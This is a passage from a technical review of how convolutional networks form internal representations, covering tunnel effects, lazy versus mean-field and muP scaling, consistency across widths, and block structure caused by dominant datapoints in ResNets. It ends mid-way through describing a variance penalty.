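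Harun and colleagues object to the 95% criterion because it ignores OOD accuracy. In one 17-layer VGG network, OOD accuracy began to fall after layer 9, but the probe for the original classes didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. They instead measured

OOD accuracy retained = 100% × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (best accuracy at any layer),

averaged over eight new datasets. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels (less than 80% retained), 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones, and 4 had negligible ones or none (at least 95% retained). These counts don't show how common tunnels are in practice, because Harun and colleagues deliberately included many unfavourable settings. Half of the networks, for example, trained without data augmentation, which varies the training images at random.

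They then compared networks that differed in one respect.

| Change | OOD accuracy retained before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Reducing a VGG network from 17 layers to 11 | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Removing max pooling from the first two stages of VGG networks (32×32 images) | 64.9% | 84.4% |

Raising the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel when the number of training images was fixed at 10,000. Adding more images of the same 100 classes had relatively little effect. Across all the architectures, higher image resolution had only a small effect on the share of OOD accuracy retained, and going from 32×32 to 64×64 had no significant effect. In the 17-layer VGG network, however, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with 32×32 images and only layers 13 to 16 with 224×224 images.

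In a statistical model that combined eight factors, the number of classes had the largest effect on this share and augmentation the second largest. Overparameterisation, which Masarczyk and colleagues had treated as the main cause, had a minor effect. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis. They proposed that the extractor lengthens as the training images become more diverse, and takes up the whole network when they are diverse enough.

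They also probed eight widely used models pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, and most had no tunnel. Four of the eight were vision transformers. Of the four convolutional networks, the two versions of ConvNeXt had no tunnel and the two versions of ResNet-50 had weak ones. These results are encouraging for people who reuse ImageNet features, but four convolutional networks is a small sample.

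The two groups also disagree about whether a tunnel is specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. Exchanging the tunnels of the two saved networks changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Harun and colleagues repeated the exchange with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy on the first set fell from 74.4% to 54.3% at the higher resolution. They located the tunnel with the original 95% criterion, so their stricter measure doesn't explain the difference. A tunnel may be reusable only when the tasks are simple, or only in networks like VGG-19 whose tunnels are long.

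### Why some networks compress more than others

*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the variation to the size of the class scores at the start of training. If the scores are small, softmax gives every class nearly the same probability, and the network has to enlarge the scores to lower its loss. Dividing the scores by a constant above 1, called the temperature, has the same effect as starting with small scores.

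A network can enlarge its scores efficiently by aligning its layers so that each layer most amplifies the strongest direction in the previous layer's output. The amplification then multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer doubles the strongest direction and multiplies another by 1.5, the ratio of their variances grows by a factor of (2/1.5)² = 1.78 per layer. After 13 layers the ratio exceeds 1,000, and the weaker direction no longer counts towards the numerical rank under the 2023 paper's definition. The collapse also sustains itself, because the gradient for a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the layer's input. This mechanism could explain why rank falls within the first few dozen steps, though Masarczyk and colleagues documented it in most detail in a fully connected network.

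They tested the effect on whole networks by lowering the initial scores. In the table, "layers needed" is the share of the network up to the first layer where a probe reaches 99% of its accuracy at the last layer. "OOD loss" is the fall in OOD accuracy from the best layer to the last, as a percentage of the best layer's accuracy.

| Network | Training set | Layers needed, standard scores | Layers needed, lower scores | OOD loss, standard scores | OOD loss, lower scores |
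|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 68% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 100% | 82% | 5% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 100% | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 53% | 64% | 64% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 58% | 58% | 53% |

The standard ResNets have no tunnel by this strict threshold, but lowering their initial scores creates one. VGG-19, whose initial scores are already small, has a long tunnel either way. Having many layers therefore doesn't guarantee a tunnel, since the same architecture trained on the same images can have one or lack one. Masarczyk and colleagues also argue that wider layers produce larger activations. If larger activations raise the initial scores, widening should weaken compression, which doesn't fit their earlier conclusion that wider networks have longer tunnels.

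One clear benefit of compression is that it makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and measured how well a detector could tell CIFAR-10 images from familiar ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Lowering the initial scores raised the result from 62.4% to 76.4%.

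## Do features still form in very wide networks?

A hidden layer with thousands of channels can change a network's output a lot even if each channel changes only slightly. In a wide enough network, training might therefore fit the data while leaving the hidden representations almost as they were at random initialisation. Whether this happens depends on how the initial weights and the learning rate scale with width. Some scalings freeze the representations as width grows, and others let them keep changing at any width.

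### How far one hidden unit moves

The simplest case is a fully connected network with one hidden layer of n units and one output:

f(x) = s Σᵢ vᵢ φ(hᵢ), with hᵢ = uᵢ · x.

Here uᵢ holds the weights from the input x to unit i, vᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output, φ is the nonlinearity and s is a fixed output scale. All weights start as random numbers of about size 1. The terms of the sum have random signs and partly cancel, so the sum is typically about √n in size. Setting s = 1/√n keeps the initial output at about size 1 for any width.

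One step of gradient descent on a training image x′, with learning rate η, changes unit i's input for an image x by

Δhᵢ = −η χ s vᵢ φ′(hᵢ(x′)) (x′ · x),

where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. With a fixed learning rate, only s depends on the width. Each unit therefore moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000.

The output still changes by a normal amount. To first order, unit i changes it by s vᵢ φ′(hᵢ) Δhᵢ, and adding up the units gives

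Δf(x) ≈ −η χ (x′ · x) s² Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(hᵢ(x)) φ′(hᵢ(x′)).

With a ReLU, none of the terms in this sum is negative, so they add up in proportion to n, and s² = 1/n cancels the growth. Units with positive output weights move one way and units with negative ones move the other way, so their effects on the output reinforce each other. (The updates to the output weights vᵢ contribute a change of similar size.)

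The complete formula for one step, including both sets of weights, is

f_new(x) ≈ f(x) − η χ K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the output for image x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that with this scaling the kernel approaches a fixed formula as width goes to infinity and then stays constant throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the random starting point.

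Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this behaviour lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, and show that width is only one way to produce it. If we multiply almost any model's output by a large number α and make that output start at zero, the weights need to move only about 1/α to fit the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduced a version of their experiment in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, training a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the larger network's weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

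In the lazy limit, training doesn't make the hidden layer a better source of features for other tasks. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) defines the feature kernel as the table of dot products between images' activations, divided by the width n. A linear classifier trained on a frozen layer depends on that layer only through this table. Lazy training doesn't change the table, so the classifier does no better than it would on an untrained layer. Yang and Hu proved that the earlier training doesn't help when the whole network is fine-tuned on a new task either.

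### Mean-field scaling

The movement stops shrinking if we reduce the output scale to s = 1/n and multiply the learning rate by n. In the formula for Δhᵢ, the two factors cancel, so each unit moves by about 1 at any width. This is called mean-field scaling, a term from physics. In a very wide layer, we can follow the distribution of all the units instead of each unit separately.

| Scaling | Output scale | Learning rate | Unit's movement, n = 100 | Unit's movement, n = 10,000 | Initial output, n = 10,000 | Output change per step |
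|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 1/√n | η | 0.1 | 0.01 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Mean-field | 1/n | ηn | About 1 | About 1 | 0.01 | About 1 |

The output now starts close to zero, because the sum is still about √n in size and the network divides it by n. The units have to change substantially to produce an output of normal size.

Yang and Hu proved that the same two outcomes are the only ones possible in networks with more layers. They considered every scheme in which the size of the initial weights, a multiplier on each layer and the learning rate vary as powers of the width n, except those in which activations or outputs grow without limit or the output never changes. In the remaining schemes, training moves the last hidden layer's activations by about n^(−r), where r ≥ 0. At infinite width, the network learns features if r = 0, and training follows a fixed kernel if r > 0.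 The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width.

PyTorch's default initialisation leads to lazy training. In Yang and Hu's analysis, its learning rate must fall as 1/n to keep the outputs from blowing up, which makes r equal to ½. When they trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the maximum usable learning rate also fell as 1/n. This result concerns the infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu note that it doesn't contradict the feature learning seen in networks of finite width.

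### The maximal update parametrisation

Yang and Hu's own scheme, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), extends mean-field scaling to networks with many layers. It has three requirements:

1. Activations in every hidden layer start at about the same size at any width.
2. Each layer's weights move as much as they can without making activations or outputs grow with width.
3. The resulting change in activations doesn't shrink as width grows.

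*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that meet them for stochastic gradient descent. The output scale s is now part of the output weights.

| Layer | Initial variance, neural tangent | Learning rate, neural tangent | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | η | 1 | ηn |
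| Hidden | 1/n | η/n | 1/n | η |
| Output | 1/n | η/n | 1/n² | η/n |

Initial weights and updates must be scaled differently because their contributions grow at different rates with width. A hidden unit sums n products of weights and activations. The initial weights are random, so the sum grows only as √n, and weights of size 1/√n keep it at about 1. Updates are correlated with the activations they multiply, so their effects grow in proportion to n, and each weight may change by only about 1/n. Under μP, the gradient for a hidden weight is already about 1/n because the output weights are small, so the learning rate needs no further correction.

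In a convolutional network, n is the number of channels. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a filter's fan-in, the number of inputs it adds up, as the number of positions it covers times the number of input channels. A 3×3 filter covers nine positions at any width, so the factor of nine changes the constants but not the powers of n. The first convolution, which always reads three colour channels, counts as the input layer, and the final classifier counts as the output layer.

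Suppose we widen a ResNet from 64 channels to 512 and train it with stochastic gradient descent. μP multiplies the first convolution's learning rate by eight and leaves the rate for the other convolutions unchanged. It divides both the classifier's learning rate and the typical size of its initial weights by eight.

Depth needs a separate correction, because each residual block adds its output to its input. If the output and input are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each block doubles the variance, and 54 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁶. Dividing each block's output by √K before adding it, where K is the number of blocks, reduces the total growth to (1 + 1/54)⁵⁴, or about 2.7. Batch normalisation also limits this growth in ordinary ResNets.

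Wu and colleagues combined the √K correction with a version of μP that sets the average size of the first update across layers, and derived that the learning rate should fall as depth to the power −3/2, counting each residual block as one layer. A network four times as deep would need an eighth of the learning rate. They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet by finding the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss after one epoch at each depth. Without normalisation, the measured exponents were between −1.33 and −1.39 for plain convolutional networks and between −1.36 and −1.57 for ResNets. Adding batch normalisation changed the exponent for ResNets from −1.44 to −1.70, further from the prediction, so the rule is only approximate for standard ResNets.

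We can divide each block's contribution by K instead of √K. In a very deep network, random contributions then cancel almost completely, leaving only consistent ones. The representation therefore changes smoothly from block to block, whereas with √K it also wanders randomly. According to Simon and colleagues, the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, and it isn't yet clear which limit is more important to study.

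### Are ordinary networks lazy?

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of convolutional networks. They widened a VGG-11 by a factor of eight and a ResNet-18 by a factor of seven, and trained both on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the output multiplied by 10⁷. They confirmed that training was lazy with the scaled output by checking that the same ReLU units were active on the same images before and after training.

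| Network | Training accuracy, normal | Test accuracy, normal | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8× channels | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, 7× channels | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The normal networks are not lazy, since lazy versions of the same networks are about 30 percentage points less accurate. But this gap overstates how much learned features contribute. The lazy networks didn't fit their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned optimisation problem, in which some directions in weight space train far more slowly than others. Other methods with fixed features did much better. One based on random features had reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10, and a lazy network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4%.

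Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard initial weights become lazy as the width of every layer approaches infinity, but they conclude that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### What wide layers represent

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) compared narrow and wide convolutional networks by visualising whole layers. Its method, the activation atlas, arranges a layer's activations for the training images on a two-dimensional map, with similar activations close together. It then divides the map into a 15×15 grid and averages the activations in each cell. For each average, an optimisation program searches for an image that activates the layer in the same direction.

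Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained two networks on MNIST digits, one with 20 units in its last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% test accuracy and grouped the digits by class. Only the wide layer also separated fours with a closed top, twos with a loop, and sevens with a crossbar from other examples of the same digit. On CIFAR-10, where they widened the convolutional layers as well, the wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for the narrow network.

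By contrast, images that strongly activated a single unit looked less natural in the wide networks than in the narrow ones. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not find any small group of units in the wide layers that behaved like those in the narrow layers, and concluded that wide layers spread information over many units.

They then tested whether the extra detail was useful for new tasks. They trained convolutional networks to sort CIFAR-100 images into three broad classes: aquatic mammals, fish and flowers. They then froze everything below the final classifier and trained a new classifier to distinguish the 15 more specific classes within those groups, such as beavers and dolphins. Widening the last hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the broad classes but improved accuracy on the specific ones.

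This result fits the idea that wide networks keep information their training task doesn't require. However, wider layers also give the new classifier more features, so untrained networks of the same widths would have been a stricter baseline. Gilboa and Gur-Ari instead used a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which reached 37.5%.

A second transfer experiment used fully connected networks with equal numbers of parameters. The networks first learned to predict how far a digit had been shifted sideways, and a new classifier then learned to recognise the digit. Transfer improved greatly with width, but the widest network was also the shallowest, with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, while the narrowest had 20 layers of 250. Depth may explain why the narrow networks transferred badly, since the last layers of deep networks often discard information that the original task doesn't need.

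Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained their CIFAR-10 networks with standard initial weights and a learning rate of 1/n, a combination that makes training lazy as width grows. Yet the wide network's atlas was full of recognisable images, while an untrained network's was not. One explanation is that 2,048 units is still far from the infinite-width limit.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggest another possibility, that the features occupy only a few directions. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units with activations of about size 1, so the activation vector has a length of about 100. If each activation changes by 0.01, the vector moves a distance of 1, or 1% of its length. But a random vector of this length has a component of only about 1 along the single direction that determines an output, so the change in that direction can be as large as the starting value. CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, so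 it could miss such a change almost entirely.

### Agreement across widths under μP

If μP works as intended, widening a network should eventually stop changing what it learns. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), using ResNet-18s of many widths, starting from a base network with 64 channels. They trained one group of networks for a single pass through CIFAR-5M, the five-million-image imitation of CIFAR-10 that Refinetti and colleagues also used. They trained another group on about a million ImageNet images with heavy augmentation, so the networks rarely saw exactly the same picture twice.

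On CIFAR-5M, the loss curves of networks with about 128 channels or more were nearly identical for the whole pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks with about 512 channels stayed close to the infinite-width limit for four passes. Narrower networks followed the same curve at first, but the narrower the network, the sooner it fell behind.

Networks with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared scores for individual images. As width grew, the score for the correct class approached that of the widest network, and the difference in scores between successive widths shrank.

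The hidden layers were also similar across large widths. Before training, the inputs to the ReLUs in the last block followed a bell curve. Training changed the shape of this distribution in nearly the same way at every large width. The tables of similarity between images also converged as width increased, in every block of the network. According to mean-field theory, the units of a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so widening the layer is like taking a larger sample from the same population.

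These results are strong evidence that width alone doesn't stop features from forming. The hidden layers changed substantially during training, and the change didn't shrink as the networks got wider. The choice of scaling was essential. Vyas and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by training four-layer convolutional networks with both scalings, matched so that they behaved identically at 128 channels. With neural tangent scaling, wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse, and their neural tangent kernels became less aligned with the correct labels. With μP, wider networks learned slightly faster.

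Vyas and colleagues could not calculate the infinite-width limit for a ResNet, so they used their widest network as a stand-in. The agreement is therefore not a direct test against the infinite-width theory. In the CIFAR-5M networks, they also replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the minibatch.

### Why averaging narrow networks isn't enough

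Vyas and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several narrow networks with different seeds helped, but a single wide network still had a lower loss. The gap was larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-5M. Adding more networks was unlikely to close it, because on ImageNet the benefit of averaging levelled off after about three. The greater influence of random initial weights in narrow networks therefore doesn't fully explain why they differ from wide ones, since averaging would roughly cancel that effect.

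Narrow networks therefore differ from wide ones systematically as well as randomly. To find out why, Vyas and colleagues calculated the neural tangent kernels of the trained CIFAR-5M networks. Each kernel has some directions that a network would learn quickly and others that it would learn slowly. These speeds were almost the same at every width, but more of the task lay along the slow directions in narrow networks.

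### Late training and repeated data

The agreement between widths no longer holds when networks train on the same images many times. Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many epochs on 200,000 CIFAR-5M images. The training loss still depended on width even among the widest networks, with or without averaging. The differences nearly disappeared on test images, so in this case the networks generalised about equally well.

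When networks were trained on 50,000 images, half of them mislabeled, width also affected test performance. Some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wide ones, which never happened with fresh data. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T networks of different widths had similar loss curves for about five epochs, then the curves diverged sharply.

This matters for most of the research on hidden-layer representations, which relies on long training with repeated data. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, trained for 300 epochs. Vyas and colleagues found that the last layer's similarity tables agreed across widths after 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, when accuracy was about 95%, but this agreement may not hold after 300 epochs.

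Finite width also has a growing effect in long runs on fresh data. After two epochs on ImageNet, the training loss closely followed the formula

loss = C N^(−β) + D,

where N is the width and C, β and D are fitted constants. The standard theory of small corrections to the infinite-width limit predicts β = 1 for every task. The measured exponents differed significantly from 1 and varied by task, so that theory doesn't describe networks well late in training. Vyas and colleagues also limit their claim to a fixed training time. If training gets longer as networks get wider, which is common in practice, the networks might not approach the limit at all.

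### Rich features at infinite width

According to Simon and colleagues, researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Theorists have recently turned to what those features are like. Chen and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks under μP, features move far from their starting values but remain linearly independent, so no training image's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others.

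Linear independence guarantees that training can't settle at a bad solution. When training has converged, the gradient for the output weights is zero:

Σᵢ χᵢ zᵢ = 0,

where zᵢ is the last hidden layer's activation vector for image i, and χᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for that image. If the vectors are linearly independent, the sum can be zero only if every χᵢ is zero, so the network has fitted every image as well as possible.

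Other scalings let features change or keep them diverse, but not both. Under neural tangent scaling, the features are linearly independent but stay close to their random starting values. A deep version of mean-field scaling that divides by n in every layer after the first lets features move, but they become too similar to each other. Chen and colleagues saw these differences in three-layer fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. At large widths, only μP gave features that both changed and stayed diverse.

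The theorem doesn't prove that training converges or that the solution works on new images. It also requires a smoother nonlinearity than the ReLU. Linear independence is a weak sense of "rich", since random features are also linearly independent, and features tightly clustered by class can be too if they haven't collapsed completely.

### What the limits leave open for convolutional networks

Many theorists treat real networks as noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. It implies that finite size saves computation but generally makes performance worse. A wide network might gain the same benefit from stopping training earlier as the narrow ensembles that did better on wrong labels, so those ensembles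 may not be a counterexample. Refuting the hypothesis would require a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide.

The strongest proofs concern fully connected networks. Yang and Hu's mathematical method also applies to convolutional networks, and experiments by Vyas and colleagues suggest that the main conclusion holds for them too. But in these limits the number of channels goes to infinity while the filter size, the image size and usually the number of layers stay finite. To find out how these choices affect the learned features, researchers have to solve the equations for a particular architecture and dataset, which they have done mainly for simplified cases. We therefore can't predict whether a ResNet will rely on texture or shape just from knowing that a feature-learning limit exists.

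Similarity tables also do not fully determine how a network learns. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that predicting a wide network's progress requires two tables for each layer, along with the network's current errors. One table compares the activations for each pair of images, and the other compares the gradients that reach the layer. Two networks whose activations have the same geometry at a checkpoint can therefore learn different things from the next batch of images.

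The similarity tables also don't determine what individual channels do, because rotating a layer's activations leaves the tables unchanged. As Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out, single units can change what they respond to while the table and the network's performance remain stable. Two wide networks could therefore have identical similarity tables but no channels in common.

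## Why do many layers in large networks look alike?

In a ResNet that is very deep or very wide relative to its training set, many consecutive layers often have linear CKA scores close to 1 with one another. Nguyen and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it block structure. In 2022 they traced it to a small group of test images whose activations are far larger than the others'. These few images largely determine the scores, so the scores can overstate how similar the layers are.

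Kornblith and colleagues saw an early sign of the pattern in 2019. In a plain convolutional network eight times as deep as their base model, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last layer, and probe accuracy stopped rising before the halfway point of the network.

### Reading the heatmaps

Nguyen and colleagues trained two families of ResNets on CIFAR-10. The deep networks all had the base width, with 32, 44, 56, 110 or 164 layers. The wide networks had 14, 20, 26 or 38 layers, each combined with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 times the base width. For each network they calculated the CKA between every pair of layers and plotted the scores as a heatmap.

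Both axes of the heatmap list the layers from input to output, and the colour at row i and column j shows how similar layers i and j are. The diagonal is always 1, because each layer is identical to itself, and the heatmap is symmetric about it. If the representation changes steadily from layer to layer, the colours darken with distance from the diagonal. A run of nearly identical layers appears as a bright square.

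In small ResNets, the heatmap of similarity between layers showed a checkerboard pattern. The output of a residual block still contains its input, so the outputs of successive blocks resemble one another. Activations inside the blocks resemble these outputs less. The heatmap includes both the outputs and the activations inside the blocks, so light and dark cells alternate.

As the networks became deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the last two stages. Its size and position varied, but it was visible in all five runs that Nguyen and colleagues plotted for a deep network and all five for a wide one. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections, so those connections are not its only cause. Nguyen and colleagues could not run the same test on deep networks, which perform poorly without residual connections.

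### Capacity relative to the training set

Block structure could depend on a network's absolute size or on its size relative to the training data. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues kept the architectures fixed and trained them on smaller and smaller class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10, but still used the full test set for the heatmaps. With less training data, narrower and shallower networks also developed block structure. The same happened on CIFAR-100.

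The number of weights per training image is too crude a measure of relative size to predict which networks will have a block structure. The table shows four examples from CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights | Weights per training image | Block structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44 (1×) | 0.66 million | 13 | No |
| ResNet-110 (1×) | 1.7 million | 34 | Yes |
| ResNet-38 (2×) | 2.2 million | 44 | No |
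| ResNet-38 (10×) | 55 million | 1,100 | Yes |

ResNet-38 (2×) has more weights than ResNet-110 (1×), but only the deeper ResNet-110 has a block structure. In these examples, adding layers produced a block structure with fewer parameters than adding channels did.

Task difficulty also seems to matter. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes than CIFAR-10, block structure appeared only in deeper networks, so Nguyen and colleagues added base-width networks with 218 and 224 layers.

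### One direction shared by many layers

Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a single large component could make many layers look alike. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of each layer's variance the first principal component explained, comparing the first components of every pair of layers, and recalculating CKA after removing the first component from each layer.

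Inside the bright square, the first component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing it almost eliminated the square. In networks without block structure, the first component explained much less of the variance and differed between layers, and removing it changed the heatmap little.

The layers inside the square still apply a nonlinear function to their input rather than copying it, since about the same share of ReLU activations was above zero there as elsewhere in the network. But they add little to accuracy. Linear probes became steadily more accurate from layer to layer in networks without block structure, while they barely improved inside a block structure.

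Nguyen and colleagues then deleted residual blocks from trained networks, starting at the end of each stage and working backwards, while leaving the shortcuts in place. Deleting blocks from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with block structure, but reduced it more in networks without. The drop in accuracy also varied by seed and appeared to depend on how large and clear the bright square was. In a 2021 summary, they suggested that these layers may refine the representation less efficiently than expected.

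The flat probe accuracy resembles a tunnel, but similarity scores define block structure, and the two can have different causes.

### Different images dominate different runs

Nguyen and colleagues compared two networks trained from different seeds and found that the layers inside their block structures were highly dissimilar, while the layers outside showed some similarity. In ResNet-38 (1×), which has no block structure, comparisons between seeds looked much like comparisons within one network. The component that persists through hundreds of layers in a block structure may therefore not capture something general about the images, since networks trained from different seeds would be expected to share such a component.

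In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explained this by identifying which images the component depended on. For a layer inside the block structure, they calculated each test image's position along the layer's first component. Most images had small values, but a separate group, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median.

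The dominant images had blue backgrounds of various shades in one ResNet-164 (1×) and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Within each network, the same images dominated layers 250 and 500. (These numbers exceed 164 because they count every operation.) Networks without block structure had no separate group of dominant images, and the images with the highest values differed between layers.

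The pattern also appeared in networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a dataset of microscope images of tissue. The dominant images had large dark spots in some of these networks and clear pink backgrounds in another.

A small group can dominate a layer because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose that most images lie at a typical distance of 1 from their centre, and that a share q of the images lies a distance A away in one direction. The group adds a variance of about

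q(1 − q)A²

along that direction, compared with a total of 1 for the ordinary scatter. If q is 1% and A is 30, the group adds 8.9, so 1% of the images supply about 90% of the variance. Two layers that share this direction therefore have a CKA close to 1.

The same arithmetic explains the differences between seeds. Suppose that blue images dominate one network and white images dominate another, with no overlap between the groups. The first component of each network mainly separates its own group from all the other images. If each group is a share q of the test set, the correlation between the two components is

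−q / (1 − q).

For q = 1%, this is about −0.01. CKA uses the square, 0.0001, so the score is close to zero even if the two networks arrange the remaining 98% of images identically. The low scores between seeds therefore don't show that the networks learned different features for most images.

### Testing the cause

Nguyen and colleagues first measured the length of each image's activation vector. In layers with block structure, the dominant images' vectors were much longer than the median for their minibatch. Across images, vector length was highly correlated with position on the first component. Dominant images therefore have large activations that point in similar directions.

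To check that the background colour was responsible, they made solid-colour images, each filled with the colour of a photograph's top-left pixel. In the network dominated by blue backgrounds, a solid blue image produced larger activations than the photograph it came from, but a solid white one did not. The other network showed the reverse. Solid green images didn't strongly activate either network. Since these images contain no objects, colour alone is enough to produce the large activations.

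Finally, Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant images from the test set and recalculated the heatmaps without retraining. In all three runs of ResNet-164 (1×) that they examined, the block structure disappeared once they had removed 10% of the images. In one run, removing 1% (100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough.

The number of dominant images varies between networks. In a random minibatch of 128 images, ResNet-164 (1×) had 2 (about 2%) and ResNet-38 (10×) had 14 (about 11%). This may be why removing 1% is enough in some cases but not in others.

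Dominant images explain the bright square but probably not the flat probe accuracy. Removing 100 images from a test set of 10,000 can change a probe's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a plateau across many layers must reflect the other images too. Once the dominant images are removed, the heatmap shows that the layers arrange the remaining images differently, but these changes don't make the classes much easier to separate with a linear probe.

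### How the pattern develops during training

Block structure begins to form almost immediately. In a ResNet-110 (1×), the first component started to explain most of the variance around step 30, less than a tenth of the way through the first epoch. The heatmap showed some structure by the end of that epoch and hardly changed after epoch 20 of 300.

The representations kept changing for much longer than the heatmap did. Nguyen and colleagues compared the layers at each checkpoint with those of the finished network. Similarity was low for much of the first half of training, and the dominant images also changed, even though the bright square stayed in place. In a second ResNet-110 with a different seed, the square took its final shape slightly later, and the early checkpoints had very little in common with the last one.

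They also followed individual images that were dominant at the end of training.

| Network | When block structure was visible | What happened to a finally dominant image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164 (1×) | By epoch 10 | Its value on the first component dropped at epochs 120 and 240 |
| ResNet-38 (10×) | By epoch 10 | Its value stayed small until about epoch 90 |

At epochs 120 and 240, the ResNet-164 was also very different from its final version, and the image no longer produced large activations. The images that dominate a network can therefore change even when training is 80% complete.

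This makes it harder to judge from similarity scores when a layer has settled. If blue images dominate a layer at one checkpoint and white images dominate it at the end, CKA between the two can be close to zero even if the representations of the other images have barely changed. Late changes in a large network's scores may therefore come from only a small part of the test set. Repeating the comparison without the dominant images would show how much the rest of the representation had changed.

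The differences between seeds also appeared near the start of training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to both the initial weights and the minibatches the network receives.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared a layer's representations at many pairs of epochs, not just each epoch with the last. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, continuing long after it had fitted the training set. Their heatmaps also contain bright squares, which they call similarity blocks, but these show periods of training during which one layer's representations stay similar, not consecutive layers that resemble each other.

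In the first convolution and the output of the fourth group of layers, the boundaries between these periods matched changes in what the network was learning. It first learned general patterns, then memorised unusual images, and then continued to change after fitting the whole training set. Other layers followed these phases less closely. The boundaries were clearer with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. Sharon and Dar's results confirm that representations can reorganise late in training, but they don't show whether a switch in dominant images causes this.

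*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) offers one possible reason why backgrounds become dominant. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, small groups of images had features large enough to dominate the network's output from the start through most of training. One such feature was a blue sky, which usually indicates an aeroplane but also appears in some images of other classes. One training step made "plane" more likely for every image with a sky, and the next step reversed the change. The loss on planes with sky backgrounds oscillated by growing amounts, and the loss on other images with sky moved in the opposite direction. Blue backgrounds are prominent in both studies, but a link between these oscillations and the changing dominant images is still a conjecture.

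### Training without block structure

If a dominant first component causes block structure, limiting that component during training should prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for each layer:

penalty = α × max(λ / ‖X‖²_F − 0.2, 0).

X holds the layer's centred activations for the minibatch, and λ is the sum of squares along the first component. The fraction is therefore the share of variance that the first component explains. The penalty is zero when this share is 20% or less and 0.7α when it is 90%, where α sets the penalty's strength.

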